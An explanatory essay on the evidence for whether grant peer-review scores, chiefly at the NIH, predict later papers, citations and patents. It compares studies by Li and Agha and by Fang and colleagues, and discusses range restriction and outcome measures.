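# Does Peer Review of Research Proposals Predict Which Research Succeeds?

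## How are research proposals judged, and what would it mean for the scores to predict anything?

In grant peer review, outside experts judge research proposals before a funder decides which ones to pay for. Most public funders of science use some version of it. The experts usually give each proposal a score, and the scores strongly influence who gets money. Whether the scores predict anything about how the research turns out is an empirical question. Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, because the NIH has kept numerical scores for decades and its grantees name their grants in the resulting papers.

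Whether peer review predicts which research succeeds matters to anyone who must approve research they could not have designed. More people will be in this position as AI systems begin to propose their own research. People in this position rely on good work being easier to recognize than to produce (the generator-verifier gap). Grant review is one of the few settings where experts have made hundreds of thousands of such judgments and someone has recorded the outcomes.

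### One application's path through the NIH

Most of the research has examined a two-stage form of review that the NIH began to alter in late 2025. When a scientist applies for an R01, the NIH's main grant for a single investigator-led project, the NIH first assigns the application by topic to a study section, a panel of outside scientists that scores applications in one field. At least three members of the panel write critiques, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), and each gives the application a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). If the average of those scores falls in the better half of the panel's applications, the panel generally discusses the application at its meeting. Otherwise the applicant receives the critiques and no overall score.

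After the discussion every member of the panel, including those who wrote no critique, votes privately with a whole number on the same scale. *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIAID, the NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases, explains that the average vote is rounded to one decimal place and multiplied by ten, so votes averaging 2.34 become an overall impact score of 23. The assigned reviewers also rate the application on separate criteria, such as the importance of the question and the strength of the investigator, but no formula ties those ratings to the overall score, and reviewers weigh them as they see fit. The overall score is supposed to express the likelihood that the project will have "a powerful influence on its field". The NIH therefore defines the score as a forecast, and it seems fair to test it as one.

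Some panels score more generously than others, so the NIH converts the scores of most R01 applications into percentiles. *Scoring and Summary Statements*, from the neurology institute (NINDS), defines the percentile as an application's rank among those the same study section reviewed at its last three meetings. A lower percentile is better. According to an archived explainer, *Comparison of Success Rates to Percentile Paylines*, applications the panel never scored are counted at the bottom of the ranking. An application at the 8th percentile therefore ranks ahead of roughly 92% of everything the panel received, including the half it did not discuss, and a panel cannot win extra grants for its field by scoring generously.

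The second stage takes place at the NIH institute that would fund the work. Program staff draw up a funding plan based on the scores, percentiles, written summaries and the institute's own priorities. An advisory council of scientists and some public representatives then recommends applications for funding, and the institute's director makes the final decision (NIH Center for Scientific Review, 2022). NIAID's *Second-Level Review* states that the council's part "is not a second scientific review". NIAID's council looks mainly at obstacles, such as unresolved concerns about human subjects or animals.

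Institutes have differed in how closely they follow the percentiles. Many have set a payline, the percentile up to which they normally fund applications. NIGMS's *Success Rate, Percentile Ranks and Grant Budgets* describes a looser practice at the general medical sciences institute, where staff also weigh the breadth of the institute's portfolio and how much other money a laboratory already has. Still, a 2015 study by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, describes institutes as generally funding applications in percentile order until the budget ran out.

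The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports most fields outside medicine, gives its outside experts less power. A program officer on NSF's staff considers their reviews and recommends an award or a rejection to a division director, according to NSF's *Merit Review Process*. A staff memo, *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), has since given program officers more flexibility. In the United Kingdom, the research councils usually collect written reviews from outside experts, let the applicant reply, and then ask a panel to rank the competing proposals using the reviews and the reply.

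### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks whether peer review works may mean any of four things. Reliability is how closely independent reviewers or panels agree on a proposal's score. Predictive validity is how well a score given before the research predicts a measured outcome. Value added is what the score predicts beyond what the applicant's record already predicts. The funding effect is whether winning a grant changes what a scientist later produces.

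Review scores can be reliable and predictive without adding anything to what a funder already knows about the applicant. Li and Agha imagine a review system that rewards applicants for the rank of their institution, without anyone reading the applications. Two panels working that way would agree perfectly, so their scores would be perfectly reliable. The scores would probably have some predictive validity too, since scientists at elite institutions tend to produce more highly cited work. But the funder could get the same information from a glance at each applicant's CV. A correlation between scores and results is therefore weaker evidence for expert review than it looks, unless the analysis accounts for the applicant's history.

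When reviewers disagree because of random error, that error limits how well their scores can predict any outcome. On the standard statistical model, a score's correlation with an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If two independent panels' scores correlate at 0.25, for example, we should not expect either panel's scores to correlate with later success at more than 0.5, even if success is measured perfectly. High reliability does not guarantee that scores predict success, because reviewers can make the same mistakes.

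The biggest problem in practice is that the money itself affects later work. The obvious test of a funder's judgment is to compare the later work of the people it funded with that of the people it turned down. But a grant pays for staff and equipment, so even a funder that chose at random might well find that its winners published more. Stephen Gallo and Scott Glisson, of the American Institute of Biological Sciences, found 48 studies that checked review decisions against some outside measure of quality or impact for their review *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (2018). Of the studies that included unfunded applicants, 91% reported at least some predictive validity, compared with 71% of the others. The money may explain part of that gap, but the two groups of studies also differ in other ways, and some of those with unfunded applicants looked only at what people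 had published before the decision.

Li and Agha compared only funded grants, which avoids the problem because everyone in the sample got the money. However, their results don't cover the proposals that the panel rejected.

Each question also matters for a different decision. A funder worried about reliability might add reviewers. A funder that learned its panels added no value could save reviewers' time and fund applicants based on their track records, even if the grants themselves were doing a great deal of good.

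### What counts as a successful grant

A test of prediction also needs an outcome to predict. In 69% of the studies that Gallo and Glisson found, the outcome was bibliometric, meaning it was based on counts of papers or citations. Only a quarter of the studies used more than one measure.

The simplest count of a grant's output is the number of papers that acknowledge it. Li and Agha counted those published within five years of the grant's approval. A paper count gives important and trivial papers equal weight, and it misses careful experiments whose negative results no journal would publish.

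Citations, the references that later papers make to a given paper, come closer to measuring influence. But a hundred citations may be ordinary in one field and exceptional in another, and older papers have had more time to be cited. Analysts therefore often normalize citations by dividing a paper's count by the average for papers from the same field and year. A paper with 30 citations scores 3.0 if the average is 10 and 0.5 if the average is 60. Li and Agha addressed the same problem by comparing only grants that the same study section had reviewed in the same year. Normalizing does not correct for other factors that raise citation counts, which Gallo and Glisson say include the number of co-authors, the prestige of the journal and whether the findings were positive. They also report Lindner and Nakamura's (2015) objection that citation counts are often higher for "exaggerated or invalid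 results", which would make citations a poor test of scientific judgment.

Citations are very unevenly spread as well. The median grant in Li and Agha's data led to 116 citations, but the mean was 291 because a small number of grants led to far more. A funder that cares mainly about breakthroughs may prefer to count highly cited papers, which Li and Agha defined as those in the top 5%, 1% or 0.1% of papers from the same year. This count ignores useful work that falls short of the threshold. It also leaves few cases to learn from, since their figures imply only about one paper in the top 0.1% for every twenty grants.

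Patents are a sign of practical use. Most NIH grants lead to none directly, so Li and Agha also counted patents that cite a paper the grant supported. Most of these patents belong to private firms. Patents can arrive many years after the grant, so recent grants look less useful than they will turn out to be. A better surgical technique or a new understanding of a disease may never appear in a patent.

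None of these measures directly captures health, which the NIH exists to improve. Li and Agha would have liked to link grants to health and survival, but judged this beyond the scope of their paper. A crude outcome measure also makes reviewers look worse at predicting success than they are, because noise in the outcome pulls any correlation towards zero. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, accepts this point but doubts that it explains everything, since other researchers have found stronger relationships between the same noisy citations and the things they were studying.

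### Correlation, variance explained and AUC

Three statistics recur in this literature. To show how they work, the example below uses ten invented proposals, all of them funded. The five with the most citations count as successes.

| Proposal | Percentile score | Citations | Success? | Failures with a worse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 90 | yes | 5 |
| B | 4 | 50 | no | |
| C | 6 | 60 | yes | 4 |
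| D | 8 | 80 | yes | 4 |
| E | 10 | 20 | no | |
| F | 12 | 40 | no | |
| G | 14 | 100 | yes | 2 |
| H | 16 | 30 | no | |
| I | 18 | 70 | yes | 1 |
| J | 20 | 10 | no | |

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. To compute it, we multiply each proposal's difference from the average percentile (11) by its difference from the average citation count (55), then add up the ten products, which gives −650. We then divide by the largest total that the spread of the two columns would allow. That maximum is the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared differences, √(330 × 8,250) = 1,650. The result is r = −0.39. A low percentile is a good score, so r should be negative if reviewers can predict anything.

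Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The variance explained is the square of r, here about 0.16, which means that a straight line predicting citations from scores accounts for about 16% of the variance in citations. The rest comes from whatever the scores did not capture, including luck.

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a better score than a randomly chosen failure. The letters stand for "area under the curve", after a graph that medical researchers use to assess diagnostic tests, and *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* gives an equivalent definition for a test that ranks patients. With five successes and five failures there are 25 possible pairs. Proposal A had a better score than all five failures. C and D each had a better score than four of them, G than two, and I than only one. That makes 16 pairs in the right order out of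 25, an AUC of 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect foresight 1. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

These statistics can disagree, usually because citation counts are skewed, so two competent analysts can reach rather different conclusions about the reviewers from the same grants. Suppose proposal G had drawn 1,000 citations instead of 100. The AUC would stay at 0.64, because G already counted as a success, but the correlation would jump from −0.39 to +0.12, as if reviewers had ranked the proposals backwards. Taking the logarithm of each citation count, which makes going from 10 to 100 as big a step as going from 100 to 1,000, brings the correlation down to −0.19.

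*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) examined 102,740 R01 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better. The scores explained 0.78% of the variance in productivity, an r of about −0.09. The AUC for identifying grants with more citations than the median was 0.54, which means that if a grant above the median were paired with one below it, the percentiles would rank them correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Such a narrow band of scores weakens any correlation, an effect called range restriction, but these values are still low.

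Gallo and Glisson report a figure that looks much better. They examined 227 past awards from another biomedical program, a third of which had led to no papers, and found that review scores explained 23% of the variance in that failure rate (p = 0.07, so chance could plausibly explain the result). But they measured the share of failures among all grants with the same score. Averaging over a group cancels much of the luck that affects each grant, which raises the share of variance explained. The 23% therefore overstates how well scores would help a reviewer choose between two individual proposals.

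## Do better NIH scores go to grants that produce more?

Among grants the NIH has funded, those with better scores have, on average, produced more papers and citations. But the difference is so small compared with the variation between grants that a score is very little help in predicting how any one grant will turn out. Two teams analyzed the same NIH records and reached nearly opposite conclusions about peer review, mostly because one looked at averages and the other at individual grants.

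### Li and Agha's 137,215 grants

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. A little over half were new projects and the rest were renewals. The percentile scores averaged 14.2, with a standard deviation of 10.17 points. Li and Agha report most of their results as the change associated with a score one standard deviation worse.

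Their method was Poisson regression, a standard tool for counts, which assumes that each extra percentile point changes the expected number of citations by a fixed percentage:

expected citations = exp(b × percentile score + other factors)

With all controls included, b was −0.0158. A score one standard deviation (10.17) worse corresponded to 14.8% fewer expected citations, since exp(−0.0158 × 10.17) is about 0.852.

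To see how much of this reflected the applicants' records, Li and Agha ran the regression six times, adding controls at each step. The table gives the loss that goes with a score one standard deviation worse.

| Model | Controls added at this step | Fewer citations | Fewer papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| 2 | Study section and year, NIH institute | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| 3 | Applicant's publication history | 15.2% | 7.4% |
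| 4 | Degrees and years since the last one | 15.4% | 7.5% |
| 5 | Earlier NIH grants | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| 6 | Rank of institution, gender, ethnicity | 14.8% | 7.3% |

Model 2 compares only grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year. This sharply lowers the figure for papers, presumably because some fields and periods produce more papers per grant than others, and slightly raises the figure for citations. Model 3 also accounts for the applicant's papers from the previous five years, the citations those papers had received by the time of the review, and how many were already among the most cited of their year. The citation figure then drops by a little over a fifth, so anyone with the applicant's publication list could have matched that part of the scores' apparent predictive power. Most of the rest is what Li and Agha call value added.

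The last three steps barely change the result. Li and Agha infer that prestige and connections are not the main reason the scores predict anything, because otherwise adding more measures of prestige should have kept weakening the result. This inference is reasonable but not certain. A panel of specialists may know things that no control variable records, such as that an applicant's last three papers were unusually careful or that the laboratory has just lost its best postdoc.

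The scores predicted exceptional papers somewhat better than they predicted citations overall. With all the controls, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 16% fewer papers in the top 5% by citations, 19% fewer in the top 1% and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. The last estimate is the least certain, with a margin of about four points either way. A score one standard deviation worse was also associated with 14% fewer patents, whether Li and Agha counted patents that acknowledged the grant or patents that cited its papers. The results for top papers suggest that critics were at most partly right that panels under budget pressure favor safe projects over potentially important ones. If that fully explained how panels score, the scores should have been worst at predicting the top papers.

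### Most of the information is at the top of the scale

Li and Agha also looked at where on the scale the scores were informative. They estimated how many citations each grant should have received given its field, year and applicant, subtracted that from the actual count, and plotted the result against the percentile score. The curve fell fastest among the very best scores, which means that a given difference in score corresponded to the largest difference in citations there.

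The pattern is clearest for papers in the top 0.1%. A grant scored near the 0th percentile could expect 0.05 more of them than a similar grant scored near the 10th. This sounds negligible, but the average grant in the sample produced only 0.05 such papers, so the gap is as large as the average itself. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles the corresponding difference was 0.0004. When Li and Agha kept only grants with scores of 15 or better, each percentile point went with 2.9% more citations, compared with 1.6% in the whole sample. (Beyond the 50th percentile worse scores went with more citations, but only about 1% of the grants had such scores, and NIH staff had presumably picked those out specially.)

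This is awkward for a funder because the scores carry less information where the decisions are harder. An application at the 1st percentile will be funded under almost any payline, but the institute's staff struggle to decide on those at the 12th and 16th.

Grants with better scores produced slightly more papers in the bottom half by citations, and the number in the bottom fifth was unrelated to the score. Li and Agha read this as a failure to screen out weak work. But better-scored grants produce more papers overall, so some of the extra little-cited papers come from higher output. Panels may also do most of their screening by rejecting applications, and the sample includes only funded grants.

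The main result held up under several checks in the paper's supplement. It hardly changed when Li and Agha extended the window for counting papers from five years to ten, or when they controlled for the size of the grant. When they counted all of the investigator's publications, including those that didn't acknowledge the grant, the effect shrank to about 1% per percentile point. Some shrinkage is to be expected, since that count included work unrelated to the proposal.

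The supplement also separates new projects from renewals. A score one percentile point better was associated with 1.8% more citations for renewals and 1.3% more for new projects. Reviewers of a renewal can see what the first grant produced, which makes their forecast easier. The figure for new projects is probably the better guide to how well experts judge research that hasn't started.

### The same grants, at the 20th percentile or better

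Fang and colleagues objected that Li and Agha's full sample included grants with scores beyond the 40th percentile, which would not be competitive today. Paylines seldom go past the 20th percentile, and at some institutes they have hovered around the 10th. Fang and colleagues therefore obtained the data and kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better. Review panels now mostly have to rank excellent proposals against each other, and a panel may be unable to do that even if it can separate an excellent proposal from a poor one.

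In this band, a straight-line fit to the scores explained only 0.78% of the variance. Straight lines fit skewed data badly, so Fang and colleagues also fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can pick up curved relationships. The random forest explained 0.98% of the variance.

They then split the grants into halves at 128 citations. The more-cited half had an average percentile score of 9.24 and the less-cited half 9.94, a difference of 0.7 points, while the standard deviation within each half was about 5.6. Even among the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, the best possible score, 334 (17%) led to no citations.

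Fang and colleagues write that if a funder could pay for only half of these grants and chose by percentile, a grant from the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded. That figure seems too high given their AUC of 0.54. With that AUC and two equal groups, funding exactly half of the grants should pick up at most about 54% of the more-cited half. The cutoff behind the 58% probably funded somewhat more than half of the grants.

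Fang and colleagues also report that only grants with scores of 2 or better drew significantly more citations than the grants at every worse percentile. They conclude that peer review cannot discriminate between percentiles 3 and 20. The test does not support so strong a claim, because it required the grants at each whole-number percentile to differ significantly even from those at the next one. There are roughly 4,900 grants at each percentile, and their citations have a standard deviation of about 600, so the difference between two neighboring averages has a standard error of about 12 citations. Their trend line for the same grants falls by only 9.6 citations per percentile point, so even a perfectly steady decline of that size would usually fail the test.

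The scores may still discriminate poorly between 3 and 20, since the slope could come largely from the best few percentiles, as Li and Agha's curves suggest. But Fang and colleagues have good evidence only that neighbors don't differ significantly, not that there is no difference across the range.

They also point out that the correlation might be spurious, because citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while paylines fell. Newer grants would therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations, even if reviewers had no foresight. Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of the award, so their correlation may be partly spurious for this reason. Li and Agha avoided this problem from Model 2 onward by comparing grants only with others from the same year.

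### How both results can be true

Li and Agha's main result is that grants with scores one standard deviation worse led to about 15% fewer citations. The average grant in their sample led to 291 citations, so 15% is about 44. The standard deviation of citations across grants was 574, so a difference of one standard deviation in score corresponds to a difference of about 0.08 standard deviations in expected citations.

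In a linear regression with a single predictor, that ratio is the correlation coefficient, and its square is the share of variance explained. Li and Agha's supplement has the numbers for a direct comparison with Fang and colleagues. In a linear regression without controls, each percentile point went with 5.3 citations:

5.3 × 10.17 ≈ 54 citations

54 / 574 ≈ 0.094

0.094² ≈ 0.009, or 0.9%

Fang and colleagues got 0.78%. The two teams found essentially the same relationship, although some commentators took Li and Agha's paper as a vindication of peer review and Fang and colleagues wrote theirs as a corrective. Li and Agha could be very confident that the relationship was real because, with 137,215 grants, their estimate is more than thirty times its standard error. But the sample size affects only how precisely we know the correlation, not how large it is.

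It is a little surprising that the two figures are so close, since range restriction should have weakened the correlation in the narrower band. The steep slope at the top of the scale seems to explain this. Scores in Fang and colleagues' sample varied about half as much as in the full sample, but each point was associated with nearly twice as many citations (9.6 against 5.3), so the two effects roughly cancel.

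Even a correlation of 0.09 can be worth having if the funder makes enough decisions. If an agency could afford only half of the grants in Fang and colleagues' sample, choosing the better-scored half instead of a random half would improve its average percentile by nearly 5 points. On their trend line, that corresponds to about 45 more citations per grant. Across a thousand grants, the agency would gain about 45,000 citations, roughly as many as 150 average grants produce. The scores explain little of the variance in citations, and in that sense Fang and colleagues are right that peer review has "a minimal impact" on the sorting of meritorious applications compared with a random ranking. But the agency would still be better off with the scores, provided that they did not cost too much to produce and that citations are roughly what it wanted.

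Scores are much less useful for choosing between two proposals, because an AUC of 0.54 is little better than a coin toss. An applicant who is rejected at the 14th percentile while a rival at the 11th is funded has good reason to think the decision was arbitrary.

### Studies of single institutes

Most studies of individual NIH institutes have found no relationship between a grant's score and its output. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, summarizes a study by Danthi and colleagues (2014) of 1,492 cardiovascular R01s at the heart, lung and blood institute (NHLBI). None of the study's citation measures rose or fell steadily with the percentile score. Kaltman, Evans and colleagues (2014) adjusted the citations for field, year and type of article, and again found no association. They also studied 1,492 NHLBI grants, apparently the same ones, so the two papers should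 probably count as one piece of evidence.

At the National Institute of Mental Health, percentile scores showed no association with productivity or citation impact across the 1,755 new R01s from 2000 to 2009, even after adjustment for field, year, funding and several characteristics of the investigators. The investigators' earlier funding and productivity, however, predicted citations moderately well.

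These samples may have been too small to show the relationship that Li and Agha found. Both cohorts consisted of new projects, for which Li and Agha found a weaker relationship. Scaling down their overall figure to account for this gives a correlation of about 0.06. A study needs roughly 2,200 grants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. It could easily have gone undetected in either cohort, and the chance of it going undetected in both is perhaps one in ten.

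The next NHLBI study, *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (Lauer and colleagues, 2015), fits this reading. It covered 6,873 new cardiovascular R01s from 1980 to 2011, more than four times as many as the earlier study. Lauer and colleagues counted articles that drew more citations than 90% of others on the same topic, of the same type and from the same year. Of the 62,468 articles the grants produced, 22% met this standard. This larger sample showed a modest association between better scores and more top articles. The AUC was 0.52 (confidence interval 0.51 to 0.53), so the scores were almost certainly better than guessing, but only slightly.

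Lauer and colleagues found that grants with better percentile scores also had larger budgets, and that the association between scores and top articles vanished when they divided the number of top articles by the money spent. Li and Agha's estimate hardly moved when they controlled for the size of the grant. Both results can hold because the two adjustments are different. Dividing by dollars assumes that a grant with 20% more money ought to produce 20% more top articles. If it typically produces only 10% more, larger grants will look inefficient, and well-scored proposals will look worse because they received more money. A statistical control instead estimates from the data how much extra output the extra money usually brings.

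The result per dollar still matters to an agency with a fixed budget. It may mean that the NHLBI's reviewers had little foresight, or that they had some but the institute offset the benefit by giving the best-scored projects more money than they could use well.

### Two funders outside the NIH

Guthrie and colleagues (2018) examined 105 studies of grant review and concluded, according to Wang, that it predicts later performance weakly at best. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which runs review panels for other organizations, produced a study with a more favorable result. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) followed a biomedical program whose funder they are not allowed to name. Between 1999 and 2006, the program received 2,063 applications and funded 227. Panels scored each application from 1.0 (best) to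 5.0, and Gallo and colleagues later added up the citations to each project's papers, adjusted for the papers' age.

They report that scores explained 44% of the variance in citations, more than fifty times the figure from the NIH. But their figure is inflated because they first averaged the citations of all grants that had the same score. They then fitted a line through the 21 averages, some of which were based on a single grant.

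Gallo and colleagues also compared individual grants. Projects with scores better than the median drew significantly more citations than the others (t = 2.66, p = 0.008). With about 220 grants, this means the split accounts for roughly 3% of the variance. The full scores might account for 5%, which is far below 44% but still several times the NIH figure. They had left out one very highly cited grant with an excellent score because they feared it would create a false trend.

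They suggest that this program's reviewers might have done better than the NIH's because it recruited new panels to suit each year's applications, allowed no resubmissions and funded projects further down the scoring scale. But scores and citations both improved over the eight years, and the analysis pools all the years together, so part of the correlation could reflect whatever changed over time rather than the reviewers' ability to compare proposals within a single competition. Citations were also very concentrated, with 30% of the grants accounting for 89% of the total, so a few projects could strongly affect the result.

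Hungary's Momentum program gives researchers up to a million euros to set up an independent group. Three or four experts rate each proposal from 0 to 100. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* (Győrffy, Nagy and colleagues, 2018) compared the ratings with what the first 117 groups in the life and material sciences later published. It measured output by the journals' impact factors (roughly, how often an average article in the journal gets cited) and by the number of papers in the top tenth of journals in each field.

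The average rating was almost unrelated to any of these outcomes. In the life sciences, its correlation was 0.09 with the journals' yearly impact factor and −0.08 with the number of papers in top journals. In the material sciences, the correlations were 0.08 and −0.12. The impact factor of an applicant's papers from the two years before the grant predicted the later impact factor far better, with correlations of 0.7 and 0.83.

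Győrffy and colleagues conclude that the experts usually failed to predict publication activity. Their data can rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one. They had ratings for 94 groups, about 47 in each field, and with so few the margin of error on a correlation is nearly 0.3 in either direction. The winners' ratings also covered a narrow band, since a proposal with an average below 75 rarely won. Correlations of 0.09 and 0.08 are about what one would expect if Hungarian reviewers were just as good as American ones.

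### Nobody has tested the current scores

Nearly all the NIH evidence comes from scores under an older system, in which panels scored applications from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. In 2009 the NIH switched to whole numbers from 1 to 9, and soon afterwards it cut R01 applications from 25 pages to 12. Li and Agha expected these changes to make little difference to how well review works, but they could not check because their sample ended in 2008.

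No published study appears to have compared scores from the newer system alone with the research that followed. Lauer and colleagues' cohort runs to 2011, so it includes some of these grants, but it mixes them with almost thirty years of older ones. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, analyzed about 123,700 R01 applications from 2010 to 2013. Reviewers' ratings of the proposed approach, and to a lesser extent of the project's significance, were the main predictors of the overall score. They followed the applications only to the funding decision and did not examine the resulting papers. Wang's survey of the field, from September 2026, cites no study of NIH scores and later output more recent than Fang and colleagues'.

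Scores could now predict a grant's output either worse or better than before. Whole-number votes are less precise, and a shorter application gives reviewers less to go on. But reviewers may have been wasting their effort on distinctions between a 1.7 and a 1.8, and on pages of experimental detail that applicants would later abandon. The NIH could find out fairly cheaply, because it has the scores, and papers from the grants it awarded in 2010 have had well over a decade to collect citations.

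## What can funded grants reveal about a system that rejects most applications?

The NIH correlations described so far all come from grants that the agency funded. They show how well panels rank funded applications, but may be a poor guide to how well panels separate those applications from rejected ones. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argue that such correlations cannot test predictive validity. Both worked at the NIH's Center for Scientific Review, which runs most of the agency's panels, so they had some interest in explaining away disappointing results. But if they are right, Li and Agha's positive result cannot show that peer review predicts success either.

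### How a project gets into the data

Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which the NIH funded 17.4%. It funded about 95% of applications in the top ten percentiles, 57% of those between the 15th and the 20th, one in six between the 25th and the 30th, and one in sixteen between the 30th and the 35th. As a result, 97% of the awards went to applications with a percentile score of 30 or better.

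Such range restriction can hide a great deal of predictive power. Lindner and Nakamura give the example of a test that Robert Thorndike developed to select trainee pilots. Scores correlated at 0.64 with completing the training, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The test was equally good in both cases, but the second figure leaves out the low scorers, whose failures had accounted for most of the correlation.

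The few funded applications with poor scores are also unusual. About 15% of the awards went to applications that would not have been funded if the institutes had followed the scores strictly. The share ranged from 3% at the institute on aging to 42% at the center for complementary medicine. NHLBI's *FY 2024 Funding and Operating Guidelines* still allowed such exceptions, setting an R01 payline at the 14th percentile but letting the institute fund some applications beyond it.

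If staff choose these exceptions well, the panel's scores will look less predictive than they are. Suppose sixteen applications near the 33rd percentile would average 100 citations if all were funded, and staff fund only the one that receives 250. A study of funded grants will record 250 citations for that part of the scale instead of 100.

Lindner and Nakamura's last objection to the scores is that the project a panel scores may differ from the one an institute funds. The institutes awarded smaller budgets and shorter terms than applicants had requested, and the cuts grew as the scores got worse. Applications with worse scores also took longer to be funded. Lindner and Nakamura infer that staff used the time to negotiate improvements, such as dropping a flawed experiment. A panel could then have been right to mark down the original proposal for that experiment, even if the revised project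 succeeded. The inference is plausible, but they have data only on money and time, not on changes to the science.

These objections are weaker against Fang and colleagues' narrower claim that panels cannot rank competitive proposals. They meant to study only scores from 0 to 20, so the narrow range is not a flaw in their design. If 2007 and 2008 were typical, staff also funded nearly every proposal in the top half of that range, which left them little room to pick favorites there.

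### Correcting for the missing applications

Psychologists who validate hiring tests have the same problem, since they never see how the rejected candidates would have performed. Their standard correction, as Revelle, in *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, gives it, is:

R = (r × S/s) / √(1 − r² + r² × S²/s²)

Here r is the correlation among the selected cases, and R is the estimated correlation for all applicants. The standard deviation of scores is s among the selected cases and S among all applicants.

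In Fang and colleagues' sample r was about 0.09 (ignoring the sign) and s about 5.6. Percentiles are ranks, so across all applications they should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, which gives a standard deviation of 100/√12, or 28.9. The ratio S/s is then 5.16, and its square is 26.6:

R = (0.09 × 5.16) / √(1 − 0.0081 + 0.0081 × 26.6) = 0.464 / 1.099 ≈ 0.42

The share of variance explained rises from 0.8% to about 18%. By this estimate, panels would be fairly good at predicting which research succeeds, but their skill would barely show among funded grants.

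However, the formula assumes that a one-point difference in percentile corresponds to the same difference in citations everywhere on the scale. Li and Agha's full sample provides a check, because it contains the same grants plus those with worse scores. In that sample, r was 0.094 and s was 10.17, so the formula gives 0.26. If the relation were linear, the formula should have given about the same result for both samples.

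A straight line also leads to impossible predictions. Fang and colleagues' trend line falls by 9.6 citations per percentile point, and the grants in their sample averaged roughly 300 citations. The line reaches zero a little beyond the 40th percentile, so it predicts negative citations for most applications. The figure of 0.42 illustrates how much selection could hide and is not an estimate of how well NIH panels predict outcomes.

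A curve that falls by a constant percentage never predicts negative citations. Li and Agha's model without controls implies a fall of about 2% per percentile point. Extending that curve over the whole scale gives a correlation of roughly 0.16 if citations vary around the curve by the same amount everywhere, and 0.24 if they vary less where the average is lower. These figures seem more believable than 0.42, but the curve was fitted almost entirely to the top third of the scale. The true relation could be steeper for applications with worse scores. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell a sound application from a seriously flawed one, and a project with a fatal flaw may produce nothing useful.

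In *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, Gross and Fleischman tested how inaccurate the formula can be. They took six sets of test scores from 913 schoolchildren, none of which met the formula's assumptions, and simulated different ways of selecting some of the children. Because they had everyone's results, they could compare the corrected correlation with the true one. The errors were reasonably small when 80% or 90% of the children were selected but reached 37% when 70% were, and the NIH selected only about 17% of applications.

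The corrected figure was still closer to the truth than the uncorrected one in five of the six data sets. The formula overshot badly in the sixth, where the slope steepened toward the best scores while the results became less spread out. The slope also steepens for NIH grants, but their citations are probably more spread out at the top, which would offset some of the overshoot.

The formula also requires selection on the score alone. Le and Schmidt (2006) note that this is rare in practice, and the NIH's exceptions violate the requirement too. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that psychologists' earlier analyses had systematically overcorrected because of such problems, and that hiring tests predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought.

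### What else distorts the correlation

The correction magnifies the whole correlation, including any part unrelated to reviewers' judgment. The rise in citation counts over the decades probably contributes little to that part, since Li and Agha's estimate for citations hardly changed when they compared grants only within the same panel and year.

Budget cuts can also make review scores look more predictive than they are. Fang and colleagues point out that exceptions to the payline tend to receive their money late in the fiscal year, often with a cut. If such a grant then produces fewer papers, its poor score will look accurate even though the institute contributed to the result. Staff's selection of promising exceptions has the opposite effect on the correlation between scores and output, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

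Skewed outcomes put a ceiling on the correlation that is easy to overlook. The citation counts in Li and Agha's data roughly fit a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithms form a bell curve). Suppose that reviewers had put grants with such counts in exactly the right order and that their percentiles were evenly spread. The correlation between percentiles and citations would still be only about 0.55, because the percentiles rise in equal steps while the citations at the top jump by hundreds. We should therefore compare the observed 0.09 with a maximum of about 0.55, not 1. This makes the reviewers look a little better, but they still fall far short of the maximum. (The AUC has no such ceiling.)

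Lindner and Nakamura think that citations alone do not measure the right thing. They argue that scientists choose references largely to persuade readers and cite only a small fraction of the relevant work. Studies with strong positive results get cited much more than equally relevant studies without them, and some papers with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong. If the NIH judged its panels by citations, it would strengthen the incentive to produce exaggerated findings.

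This criticism combines two problems with opposite effects. Random noise in citations makes reviewers look less skilled than they are. Suppose that citations correlate at 0.6 with a project's real scientific value, and that scores are related to citations only through that value. A correlation of 0.09 between scores and citations would then imply one of 0.15 between scores and value. But if reviewers and the scientists who cite papers both favor famous laboratories or fashionable topics, scores will predict citations without predicting which work is sound, and reviewers will look more skilled than they are. Lindner and Nakamura make a good case against relying on citations alone, but we can't tell from it whether better measures would raise or lower the correlation.

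### The stimulus grants of 2009

In February 2009 Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, an economic stimulus law that gave the NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. The NIH used some of the money to fund applications that had scored well but missed the payline. The applicants had written their proposals before they could have known about the money. This gave researchers a rare chance to see what a sizable group of projects beyond the payline produced.

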